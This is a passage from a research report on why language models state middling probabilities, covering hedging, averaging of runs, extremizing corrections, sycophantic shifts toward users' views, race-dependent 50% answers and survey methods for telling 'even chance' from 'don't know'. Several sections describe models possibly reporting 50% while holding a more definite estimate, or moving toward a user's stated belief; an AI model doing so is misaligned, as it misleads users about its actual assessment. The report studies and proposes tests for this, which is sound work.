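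Alur and colleagues give two examples of hedging, both about events that happened. In one, o3 estimated the chance that César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would survive another month. Because the record had stood for 14 years, the model put the chance of its falling at 0.13% in any given week, or about 0.6% over the month. The model added some risk because swimmers tend to break records at major meets, and the month included the Paris Olympics. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

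The other question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model noted that such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months. It began with 0.62, listed some risks, such as the coming election, and settled on 0.60.

The model did hedge in the swimming example, but it lowered its number by only one point for safety. The bond forecast stayed close to the historical rate, and the index's rise doesn't show that its chance of rising was much above 60%. Neither example shows a change nearly as large as one from 0.85 to 0.6.

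Yang and colleagues compared models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from Kalshi and gives each model the same news sources and current prices. For outcomes that came true, most models' forecasts were lower than the market price. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave forecasts close to 100%, even when the market was almost certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price, and Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes above it when the price was around 50% to 60%.

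Cautious forecasts look worse than they are when judged only on events that happened. Suppose 100 events each have an 80% chance, and a model gives each one 80% while the market gives each one 90%. If 80 of them happen, the market is closer on all 80, and the model seems too cautious. But the model's probabilities are exactly right, and over all 100 events it has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.17.

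Results from the full benchmark of 1,367 events also count against the idea that the models simply hedge. All five models that the study highlights had a lower calibration error than the market's 0.069, including GPT-5 (0.042) and Llama 4 Scout (0.060). GPT-5's Brier score was about the same as the market's (0.184 against 0.187), though Llama 4 Scout's was clearly worse (0.219).

### Caution without hedging

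A forecaster who knows less should usually stay closer to the base rate, the share of similar events that happen. Suppose 100 events have an 85% chance of happening and another 100 have a 35% chance. A well-informed forecaster can tell the two groups apart and gives 85% or 35%. One who can't should give 60% to all 200, because about 120 of them will happen. Anyone who looked only at the first group would see a forecast of 60% instead of 85%, even though the less-informed forecaster hadn't hedged.

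Checking calibration can show whether forecasts are too cautious. They are if events given a 60% chance happen 80% of the time, but not if those events happen 60% of the time, even if another forecaster knows more. The two Claude Sonnet models whose 50% forecasts usually came true fail this check. That doesn't prove they were hedging, since a model may sincerely underestimate how much its evidence shows. It would be evidence of hedging if a model had formed a more definite estimate than the one it reported, as in the swimming example.

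Models don't always become cautious when they lack information. Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets in August 2025, once with news search and once without. On the 64 markets that closed within the study period, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The second score is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, so without news the system must often have given forecasts far from 50% in the wrong direction. Its final formula, if it was in use, would have made those errors larger.

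Averaging is another source of middling forecasts. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each see an independent piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. If both pieces point to "yes", each forecaster should give 70%, so the average is also 70%. But someone who saw both would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. The average is too close to 50% even though neither forecaster hedged. If both had seen the same evidence, 70% would be correct.

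Disagreement between runs has a similar effect. If six runs of a model give 90% and four give 20%, the average is 62%, which none of the runs produced. Averaging also hides heaping, because the average of round numbers usually isn't round. Middling forecasts from a system that combines many runs are therefore weak evidence of how often the model itself writes middling numbers.

### Moving forecasts away from 50%

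The formula that Alur and colleagues use to counter excessive caution works on log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit toward 100%. The formula multiplies them by √3, or about 1.73, and converts the result back to a probability with the function σ:

$$p' = \sigma\left(\sqrt{3}\,\operatorname{logit}(p)\right) = \frac{p^{\sqrt{3}}}{p^{\sqrt{3}} + (1-p)^{\sqrt{3}}}$$

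Forecasters call this extremizing. It leaves 50% unchanged and moves every other forecast toward 0% or 100%, whichever is closer, so a forecast on the wrong side of 50% gets worse. An extremized forecast has a better expected Brier score only if the true frequency is closer to the new number than to the old one.

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | The correction helps if such events happen more often than |
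| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

The correction doesn't remove heaping. If a model writes 60% for a hundred different events, all hundred forecasts become 67%.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the corrected version scored 0.1076. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so the corrected score may include the step that resolves disagreements. That step alone lowered the score to 0.1125, so the correction would then account for 0.0049 of the improvement. When the team learned the size of the correction from a different set of questions instead of fixing it at √3, the score improved less, to 0.1104.

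The best multiplier for the system on these questions was 2.27, which turns a forecast of 0.60 into only 0.72. Turning 0.60 into 0.85 would take a multiplier of about 4.3, so the average distortion was much smaller than the report's example suggests.

Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They took the median forecast of about eight superforecasters for each question and found that the best multiplier was 1.72, almost exactly √3. RLHF can't explain a multiplier above 1 for people. A more likely reason is that each person had some information that the others lacked, as in the example of the two forecasters. The value √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on combining several people's forecasts. The system's higher multiplier could reflect some additional caution in the model, but it could also reflect differences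 among the ten runs.

A later study found that the same correction made forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 use web search to forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds of its forecasts by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The change is small, and the study doesn't report whether it is statistically significant.

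An important difference is the input to the correction. The newer paper describes its input as an average of several forecasts, but the starting score of 0.1517 is the one it reports for single forecasts. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Single forecasts contain more random error, which the correction magnifies. For example, if a model gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite, the correction raises the total from 120% to 134%. In the study, the average squared error in such totals rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

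When Yuan and colleagues pulled each single forecast toward the average for a group of related questions, the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1503. This suggests that random error had made some of the forecasts too extreme.

The studies also used different models, prompts and questions. GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence. This should have made its forecasts more cautious and the correction more useful, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the failure. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3 or make different errors.

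A fairer comparison, proposed here, would use single forecasts and ten-run averages from the same model on the same questions. Researchers would choose the best multiplier for each on older questions and test it on newer ones. If averaging causes the excess caution, the multiplier should be close to 1 for single forecasts and higher for averages. If the model hedges in every run, single forecasts should also need a multiplier above 1, unless random error masks the hedging. Repeating the test with averages of two, five and ten runs would help separate the two, because averaging more runs reduces random error but not the hedging common to every run.

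## Middling numbers given to avoid answering

A generally cautious model hedges whatever the subject and whoever asks. An evasive model hedges more selectively, giving a definite estimate in one setting but a number closer to the middle when the topic, the audience or the stakes change and the evidence stays the same.

Researchers can use this definition to test for evasion. Suppose a model reads a summary of a drug's early results and gives an 85% chance that the final trial will fail. A researcher then adds a line about the user's money, which has no bearing on the drug. The table gives invented replies that would fit four explanations.

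| Explanation | No mention of the user | The user has invested in the company | The user has bet against the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious style on every question | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Evasion when money is at stake | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement with the user's hopes | 85% | 60% | 95% |

The researcher would need many such questions with known outcomes. If trials that the model gives an 85% chance of failing fail only 60% of the time, the more moderate number may simply correct overconfidence.

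Even the third pattern doesn't show that the model is trying to avoid answering, which would need separate evidence. Training could teach a model to give middling numbers on certain subjects, much as it can teach it to answer a greeting with a polite phrase.

### How people edit their answers

Survey researchers have described the same behavior in people. Kleinjans and van Soest, following Schwarz and Oyserman, divide answering a question into five steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant facts, inferring an answer, mapping it onto the scale, and editing it. Trouble at any step can lead someone to say 50, but people hold back an answer only at the editing step. For example, someone asked about the chance of working full-time past 62 may say 50 because they can't recall their employer's retirement rules, or because they have firm plans to leave and prefer not to reveal them.

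When people edit their answers before giving them, social norms and a reluctance to admit ignorance affect what they report. Saying "50/50" can feel more acceptable and less likely to cause conflict than saying "don't know" or refusing to answer.

Kleinjans and van Soest studied four questions from a long-running survey of older Americans. Rounding could explain almost all the 50s about inheritances, bequests and work past 62. It couldn't explain those about future health problems that would limit work, because 50 was too common compared with 0 and 100. Respondents may have answered 50 because they found health a delicate subject or because it is hard to predict. The statistical model doesn't separate a 50 that hides an estimate from one that expresses complete uncertainty.

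### The same report from different people

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the definition in AI models. A model had to judge whether coloured chips came from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. It saw one chip, and a fictional reporter announced the colour of another from the same urn. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the prompt left this out, so the model had to state how reliable it thought the reporter was.

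A reliability of 0.5 makes the report worthless. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, and 70% of those in the blue urn are blue. A reporter who names the color of a drawn chip correctly 80% of the time will say "red" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is red, and 0.38 if it is blue. That report would raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. At a reliability of 0.5, the reporter is equally likely to say "red" for either urn, so the probability stays at 50%.

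The researchers varied only the description of the reporter. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote exactly 0.5 for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Its other answers showed slightly more trust in the Black reporters, averaging 0.85 against 0.81 for the white reporters, so general distrust of Black reporters can't explain why it wrote 0.5 for them more often.

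The distribution of replies also suggests that 0.5 was a non-answer. In every configuration, at most 1.4% of replies lay between 0.5 and 0.6, whereas a gradual increase in distrust should have put some replies just above 0.5. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged its use. In a rerun without that definition, 11.7% of replies were still exactly 0.5, and the gap remained, at 27% for Black reporters and 3% for white ones.

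Averages can hide middling numbers given to avoid answering. Luna wrote 0.5 for 27% of Black male professors and 10% of white ones, yet its average reliability rating was 0.77 for both groups because its other ratings were higher for the Black professors.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, never wrote 0.5 in 1,320 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Terra, at low effort, wrote it more often for white reporters (47%) than for Black ones (35%). The models' written reasons don't explain the numbers. Luna cited a lack of information about a Black professor's honesty and wrote 0.5, while Opus 5 noted that it had no track record for a white participant and wrote 0.9.

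### Anxious patients and serious risks

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, studied how four commercial models explain medical risk words such as "rare" and "likely". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* reports that, across 800 patient-style prompts, the models avoided giving a number more often when the prompt used anxious language or described a severe condition.

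This resembles the editing step, except that the models left the number out instead of moving it toward the middle. If the prompt had required a number, some of those refusals might have become answers of 50, but the study didn't test this.

Stakes alone may matter less. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates and asked them to choose words for the likelihood of the event and for the uncertainty of the prediction. The same kinds of estimates appeared in high-stakes stories about cancer, floods and dangerous drug reactions, and in low-stakes stories about restaurants and trips to see the northern lights. Higher stakes had no consistent effect on how well the words matched the numbers. The score for this match mainly measures whether stronger words go with higher numbers, so it could miss models softening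 their words slightly while keeping them in the same order.

Every model expressed uncertainty in a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the estimates. The models did this in the restaurant stories as well as the cancer ones, so it looks more like a general style than evasion.

### Users with an opinion

A user's opinion can change the probability a model states, even without new facts. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely an outcome was in three versions of a prompt. One gave no opinion, one said that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and one said that the user believed it. The version with the named person is a control, because anyone's opinion may be some evidence.

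The average shifts would move GPT-4o mini from a starting estimate of 50% to about 58% when the named person held the belief and 60% when the user did. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B would move from 50% to 49% when the named person held the belief and 76% when the user did. The user's opinion had a statistically significant extra effect in every model the researchers reported on.

These numbers moved toward the user's view, which is not necessarily the middle. But when the user disagrees with the model, this shift can look like a move toward the middle. If Llama started at 20% and shifted by the same amount in log-odds, it would write 44%. A researcher who saw only that change might call it evasion. Testing users with opposing views, as in the drug example, would distinguish evasion from a shift toward the user's view.

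Models may agree with users because they give users' claims too much weight, not because they are avoiding an answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats agreement this way and finds larger effects when the source seems reliable. In contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' claimed expertise made little difference, with models agreeing with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

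Research on political questions has mostly measured models' positions, not the probabilities they state. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases after persuasion based on information and 65.7% after appeals to empathy. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) also found that arguments changed models' positions, though positions on some subjects barely changed, which the study attributes to safety training. Neither result shows evasion, because an argument can supply new evidence.

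A more direct test, proposed here, would have a model estimate the chance that an official statistic, such as next year's unemployment rate, will exceed a certain value. A second version of the prompt would add that two political parties disagree about the answer. The disagreement provides almost no information about the statistic, so forecasts that moved toward 50% without becoming more accurate would fit the definition of evasion.

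### How likely is Claude to be conscious?

Questions about a model's own nature are an obvious place to look for evasion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on tests of the new model, records that the model put the chance that it is conscious at 15–20% "under a variety of prompting conditions". The model also expressed doubt about the estimate's source and validity.

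The narrow range suggests a stable number, but the card's welfare section doesn't give the prompts, the number of replies or their spread. A model that wrote "15–20%" out of habit would look just as stable as one with a consistent estimate.

Most later figures concern a different question, whether the model is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Model Welfare Assessment*, an outside summary of that model's card, and the other moral-patient figures come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

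| Model | Question | Setting | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Is it conscious? | Automated investigation with varied prompts | 15–20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Is it a moral patient? | Three interviews with extensive background material | 5–40% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Is it a moral patient? | Automated interviews | 24% on average |
| Claude Opus 5 | Is it a moral patient? | Automated interviews | 41% on average |
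| Claude Opus 5 | Is it a moral patient? | Three interviews with extensive background material | 15–35% |

Opus 5's number fell when the interviewers supplied more background. This doesn't fit the definition of evasion, since the background may have contained relevant evidence and the number moved away from 50%. Anthropic suggests that Opus 5 may have anchored on the answers of an earlier model, Mythos 5, because the background included that model's system card. Opus 5's average was also higher than Mythos 5's. Anthropic thinks Opus 5 was more willing to accept that something could be a moral patient without conscious experience, so the higher average need not mean that it believed more strongly in its own consciousness.

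Eleos AI Research's interviews with two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview give a better hint of evasion. Eleos found that the model said it was uncertain when asked whether it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified "yes" when pressed, according to Anthropic's card for the model. The "yes" might be a more definite view that the first reply left out, or the pressing might have produced it. The published summary gives no probabilities to compare.

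The essay *Claude and performative uncertainty* argues that Claude's doubt about its own experience is a trained performance. It cites an experiment where two older Claude models claimed to have experiences in at most 2% of replies to control prompts, but in all replies after a prompt telling them to focus on their own processing. Such a prompt could reveal a hidden view or invite role-play. The essay also relies on a test in which weakening internal features linked to deception made claims of experience more common. That test used Llama 3.3 70B, and the essay assumes that Claude would behave the same way.

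There is better evidence that training shaped the doubt. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's hedges to its training data and often found material about uncertainty over AI consciousness. Anthropic considers such hedging appropriate, because the model probably can't observe its own states reliably, but also calls it excessive and sometimes "overly performative". Doubt stated because of training can still be accurate, and there is no agreed answer to check these probabilities against.

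### What developers ask of their models

Published guidance for AI models mostly discourages noncommittal answers. If a developer did ask for them, its models could give middling numbers simply by following instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, which include expressing uncertainty, not lying, not being sycophantic and assuming an objective point of view. On politically or culturally sensitive questions, OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers that don't promote an agenda. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

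*Claude and performative uncertainty* quotes passages from Anthropic's constitution, the company's guidance for Claude, which say that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and be honest even when people won't like the answer. Claude may decline to share information about itself, but may not lie about itself. By that standard, Claude could openly refuse to give a probability, but shouldn't write 50% when its estimate is 85%. The constitution also says that Claude "can acknowledge uncertainty about deep questions of consciousness or experience".

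A fair summary of a political dispute may give each side equal space, but that doesn't make each side's factual claims 50% likely. Training that rewards balanced summaries might still teach models to state probabilities near 50%, though none of these documents recommends that.

### The case against calling it evasion

Only Arnold and colleagues' experiment changes the setting while holding the evidence fixed and finds that stated probabilities move to the middle. The experiment uses only one artificial task, and the racial gap is large mainly in one model. Even in this experiment, several results fit a trained habit better than an aim to avoid answering.

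The models' explanations depended on particular words. When the models wrote 0.5 for a "Black" participant, their explanations mentioned race in 65% of cases. In Spanish, they mentioned it in 70% of such cases for *afrodescendiente* but never for *negro*, which can describe the same people. A model trying to avoid judgments about race should treat the two words more alike.

An instruction to ignore the description and assess everyone in the same way raised the share of 0.5s to between 63% and 93% for every group, including reporters with no description. The instruction should have made it easier to give the usual estimate, so language about fairness may itself trigger the answer of 0.5.

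More reasoning didn't help either. Luna's gap between Black and white reporters grew from 21 percentage points at low reasoning effort to 39 at high effort. The model might edit its answer more carefully when it has more room to reason, or a trained phrase about impartiality might have more chances to appear.

A deeper objection is that the model may never have had the more definite estimate. In longer sessions at low effort, Luna rated reporters' reliability at 0.81 on average when nothing depended on the number. When the researchers then scored each stated reliability with a rule like the Brier score, without revealing which reports were true, Luna wrote 0.5 in at least 97% of first rounds and kept to it for all twelve rounds.

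Under that rule, 0.5 always earns 0.75 points. A model that estimated an 80% chance that the reporter was right would expect 0.84 points for writing 0.8. So Luna's earlier 0.81 may have been a polite assumption that the reporter was honest, not an estimate, unless Luna gave up expected points to avoid the risk of a low score. If it was an assumption, changing the description switched Luna from one default number to another. But Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 0.5 less often once the researchers scored its answers, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

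When the researchers also revealed after each round whether the report had been true, Luna's stated reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over twelve rounds. By the last rounds, the difference between the estimates for Black and white reporters had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested.

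## Asking what a "50%" meant

A researcher can ask a respondent whether "50%" meant an even chance or no idea. Survey researchers have done this with people since the 1990s, either by changing how respondents give their answers or by adding a second question about the answer. Researchers have already tried one version on models, translating numbers into words and back. The other versions for models are this report's proposals.

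### A bump at 50 that depends on the format

Several surveys in the 1990s asked people to estimate fairly small risks, such as dying of breast cancer, and got suspiciously many answers of 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found in two studies that the excess appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves, but not when they chose from a scale with the possible answers marked. They attribute this to open questions bringing the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mind. Some people use the phrase to mean that they have no idea, then report it as 50.

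A year later, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, studied what makes the bump larger, using a big sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about one individual's risk. Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills said 50 more often. People also said 50 more often about events that felt harder to control. The result for number skills might also arise because people who struggle with percentages pick the middle of the scale without thinking "fifty-fifty".

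Once people have answered an open question, an analyst can't change its format. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) proposed two ways to correct such data. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 on a marked scale, then redistribute the excess 50s. In an invented example, 60 of 200 people put a risk at 50%, and the other 140 average 20%. If a marked scale would have produced only 20 answers of 50%, 40 are excess. Redistributing those in proportion to the other 140 answers lowers the overall average from 29% to 23%.

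The researchers also applied their corrections to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution, so they didn't think the problem was limited to untrained respondents. The correction repairs the distribution of answers but can't identify which 40 people had no idea. But as Gouret (2015) points out in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, taking every 50 at face value biases any aggregate statistic.

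Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, compared three response formats in a nationally representative online survey in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned people to judge their chances of dying, catching flu and other health events using an open question, a visual line from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared on clicking. Both lines produced fewer 50s than the open question, especially among people with weak number skills. Where the formats differed in how well answers predicted health behaviour and outcomes, the lines did slightly better. The lines also produced fewer 0s and 100s, which the phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain, so open questions may encourage conspicuous numbers in general.

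For a model, the nearest thing to a marked scale is a list of permitted numbers, and Dai and Wang's results show that changing the scale can change how often models round. A researcher could also copy the change of wording from the 2000 study and put two questions to a model about many companies:

- "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that [company] will still be trading in a year?"
- "Out of 100 companies like [company], how many will still be trading in a year?"

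Fewer 50s in reply to the second question would suggest that some of the original 50s were non-answers. But the second question also directs the model to base rates, which may improve its estimate. The researcher should therefore check the companies for which the first reply wasn't 50. If those forecasts improve too, the new wording has probably changed the model's estimates and not just how it reports them.

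### A way out of the question

Most prompts that ask a model for its confidence require a number. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, a study of questions about policy, argues against forcing people to answer. Without a "don't know" option, people with little information answer more or less at random, which pulls the measured balance of opinion toward 50–50. A single respondent who must give a probability can produce the same figure by answering 50.

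To find out how often a model does this, a researcher could ask the same questions with and without the second sentence of this prompt:

> What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that [event]? If you have no basis for an estimate, reply CANNOT ESTIMATE instead of a number.

Suppose a model writes 50 for 200 questions and other numbers for 800. When asked the same questions with the option to reply CANNOT ESTIMATE, it does so for 120 of the 200 and 40 of the 800. Those rates, 60% and 5%, would be good evidence that 50 often meant "I don't know". If both rates were 20%, a 50 would be no more likely than any other number to mean that.

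After each answer of CANNOT ESTIMATE, the researcher could ask, "If you had to give one number, what would it be?" If the numbers are higher for events that go on to happen than for those that don't, the model had a usable estimate and didn't give it, which would point to evasion. If the model writes 50 every time, or its numbers are unrelated to what happens, ignorance is the simpler explanation.

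Offering a "don't know" option can encourage people to choose it, much as models in the *ConfidenceBench* tests tended to write 25 once the prompt had defined it as a guess. Interviewers for the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), the survey of older Americans that Kleinjans and van Soest used, record "don't know" only when a respondent insists on it.

A researcher can measure how much the wording of an opt-out affects its use by comparing two prompts. One might say "you may reply CANNOT ESTIMATE if you prefer", and the other might allow that reply only when the model has no reason to favour one number over another. If the model opts out 10% of the time under one prompt and 60% under the other, neither figure measures how often it lacks an estimate.

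### Equally likely, or just unsure?

A follow-up question leaves the original one unchanged. In HRS's *Section P* (2020), the expectations section of that year's questionnaire, the interviewer follows up when a respondent under 65 gives a 50% chance of living to 75. The interviewer asks whether the respondent thinks it is "about equally likely" that they will die before 75 as live to that age or beyond, or is "just unsure about the chances". Respondents aged 65 and over get the same question about a later age, and another version follows a reply of 50 about working full-time past 62.

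The two answers overlap, because someone who knows nothing about their chances may for that reason consider both outcomes equally likely. Neither answer fits a person who thinks the chance is 80% but said 50% to avoid the subject. Only people who say exactly 50% are asked the follow-up question, so it can't show whether people who say 40% or 90% are any more certain.

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. Answers of 50 were more likely than other answers to come with "don't know". People with less education or weaker number skills gave more 50s, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for the link.

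The study also checked these self-reports against people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists, which should be related to their chances of survival. Numbers that people labelled "don't know" correlated less strongly with these factors. So people can, to some extent, tell which of their own probabilities carry less information.

With a model, a researcher could put the follow-up in a fresh conversation that leaves out the earlier number:

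> Which is closest to your view of whether [event] will happen? A: It is about as likely to happen as not. B: I don't know enough to say how likely it is. C: One outcome is clearly more likely than the other.

Option C, which HRS doesn't offer, is meant to identify cases where the model said 50 but had a more definite estimate. The researcher should shuffle the options, in case the model favours whichever comes first, and also ask about events for which the model gave other numbers. Because models' answers cluster at 90 and 95, how often they choose B after one of those answers matters at least as much as how often they choose it after a 50.

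In a fresh conversation, the model can't see the number it gave earlier, so it can't simply justify it. But it then assesses the event again instead of explaining the earlier number. The two assessments may differ by chance, so the researcher would need to ask each question several times.

Sarfati and colleagues found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a number, so a model asked about its 50% in the original conversation may invent its explanation. To test this, a researcher can edit the conversation so that the model appears to have written 50% where it wrote 80%, then ask whether it meant "equally likely" or "unsure". If the model explains the planted 50% as readily as its own, it is probably making up a reason to fit the text. If it disputes the number or returns to 80%, it at least has an estimate that the edit didn't erase.

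### Exact, rounded or a range

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, designed a more detailed follow-up and added it to the HRS in 2016. They analysed replies from 1,255 people without a dementia diagnosis about the percent chance that they would develop dementia. After each person gave a number, the interviewer asked, "did you mean this as an exact answer or were you rounding or approximating?" The interviewer then asked people who had rounded to answer again without rounding, and added, "If you are uncertain about the chances, you may give a range."

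Nearly half of the sample, 46.5%, had imprecise beliefs. This figure includes people who gave a range unprompted and people who first said "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances. The typical range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were 80 points or wider.

| First answer | Called it exact | Had rounded, then gave one number | Gave a range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
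| 0 | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| 50 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% |
| Whole sample | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% |

About 71% of people who said 50 had rounded, but a third of those could give a single number when asked again. People who said 50 were barely more likely than the sample as a whole to give a range, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore doubt that an answer of 50 is a special sign of having no idea.

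That seems to conflict with the earlier studies, though the comparison isn't quite like for like because the whole sample includes people who never gave a number. Among those who did, about 42% ended with a range, which is a little further below the 47.6% for people who said 50. But the many people who were certain of their 0 lower that 42%.

The surveys also asked different things. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea may call it exact, since they haven't rounded it from anything. The respondents had also already answered a question about long-term care with the same follow-up, so they knew they could give ranges. Some who would otherwise have said 50 about dementia may have given a range straight away, as 6.5% of the sample did. The 2019 results are strong evidence that many 50s are rounded or vague, but weaker evidence that few mean "I don't know".

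The second answer also may not reflect the belief behind the first. Among people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their number. When people gave a range first and then had to choose a single value, over 90% chose one inside the range. The second group had only 78 people, but the difference is a reason to ask for the range first.

Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the second answer is the true belief, and under that assumption first answers lean toward the middle. For example, people who rounded and then settled on 0% had first answered between 10% and 20% on average. But random error in the second answers would produce the same pattern, because some people who ended at an extreme by chance would really hold a milder view, and their first answers would be closer to it.

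The examples in the question may have shaped the ranges as well. The interviewer mentioned "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 10 or 20 points wide. About 60% of the ranges that people then gave had one of those two widths. People may simply like round widths, but a model could copy such examples even more closely, so a prompt for models should leave them out:

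> How likely is it that [event]? If you have a precise estimate, give one number from 0 to 100. If you don't, give the lowest and highest numbers you consider reasonable.

The researcher asks for a single number in a separate conversation. If the model answers 50 there, a reply of 47 to the range prompt suggests that it rounded, and a reply of 30–70 suggests that its belief is imprecise. A reply of 75–85 would mean that the 50 was an evasion, a default number or a chance result. Repeating both prompts would help to rule out chance.

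A researcher needs many outcomes to check a model's ranges. Events with a range of 30–50 should happen between 30% and 50% of the time. When the researcher rewords the question, the model's single numbers should also vary more for events with wide ranges than for events with narrow ones. If the model writes 40–60 for every difficult event and its single numbers vary just as much for events with narrow ranges, the range has become another focal answer.

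### From numbers to words and back

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested whether 19 models use probability words and numbers consistently. The researchers gave each model a whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it represented. They drew 30 starting numbers, ran both queries five times for each, and averaged the distance between the starting number and the model's final number.

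A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that used only a few phrases would have some error even if it used them perfectly. If it divided the scale into *k* equal bands and returned the middle of the right one, each band would be 100/*k* points wide and the average error would be a quarter of that, or 25/*k*. The table compares this minimum with the actual error for seven of the models.

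| Model | Distinct numbers returned | Minimum error | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers but was off by just five points on average, so a model can repeat a few numbers and still use the scale carefully. Four small models were off by more than 25 points on average, the error expected from always answering 50. With only 30 starting numbers, though, that expected error could easily have been two or three points higher or lower, so those four may be no worse than a model that always answers 50.

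The researchers supplied the starting numbers, so the test measures how a model uses words, not the probability it would assign to an event. The error score also doesn't distinguish the two meanings of 50. A model might turn 50 into "even chance" or "uncertain", and if it then turns the phrase back into 50, the error is zero either way, so only the phrase shows which meaning it used.

Converting an estimate into words and back can also produce a 50. People put "possible" at about 37% on average, with some answers near zero and others near 50, while the models' average was about 51%. A model could therefore turn an estimate of 30 into "possible" and then into 50. Something similar happens with human readers. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found a smaller bump at 50 when probabilities were given as numbers, or as words with numbers, than when they were given as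 words alone.

One model did use 50 much as people use "fifty-fifty". When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 nano what probability "impossible" stands for and had it explain its answer, some replies were near zero, but others were "50%, given no additional context". Even when they had to explain, models sometimes answered a different question. gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had judged how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing.

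To apply the translation to a model's own forecasts, a researcher could use two prompts in separate conversations:

> You estimated a 50% chance that [event]. Say the same thing in one short phrase, without a number.

> What probability, from 0 to 100, does the phrase "[phrase]" express? If it doesn't express one, reply NONE.

"As likely as not" should convert back to 50, and "impossible to say" to NONE. If the phrase is "quite likely" and converts to 70, it doesn't match the original 50, which then needs a closer look. The first prompt contains the number, though, so the model may translate "50%" into words without considering the event. A stricter version would have the model describe the event's likelihood in words before giving any number.

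### Questions with known answers

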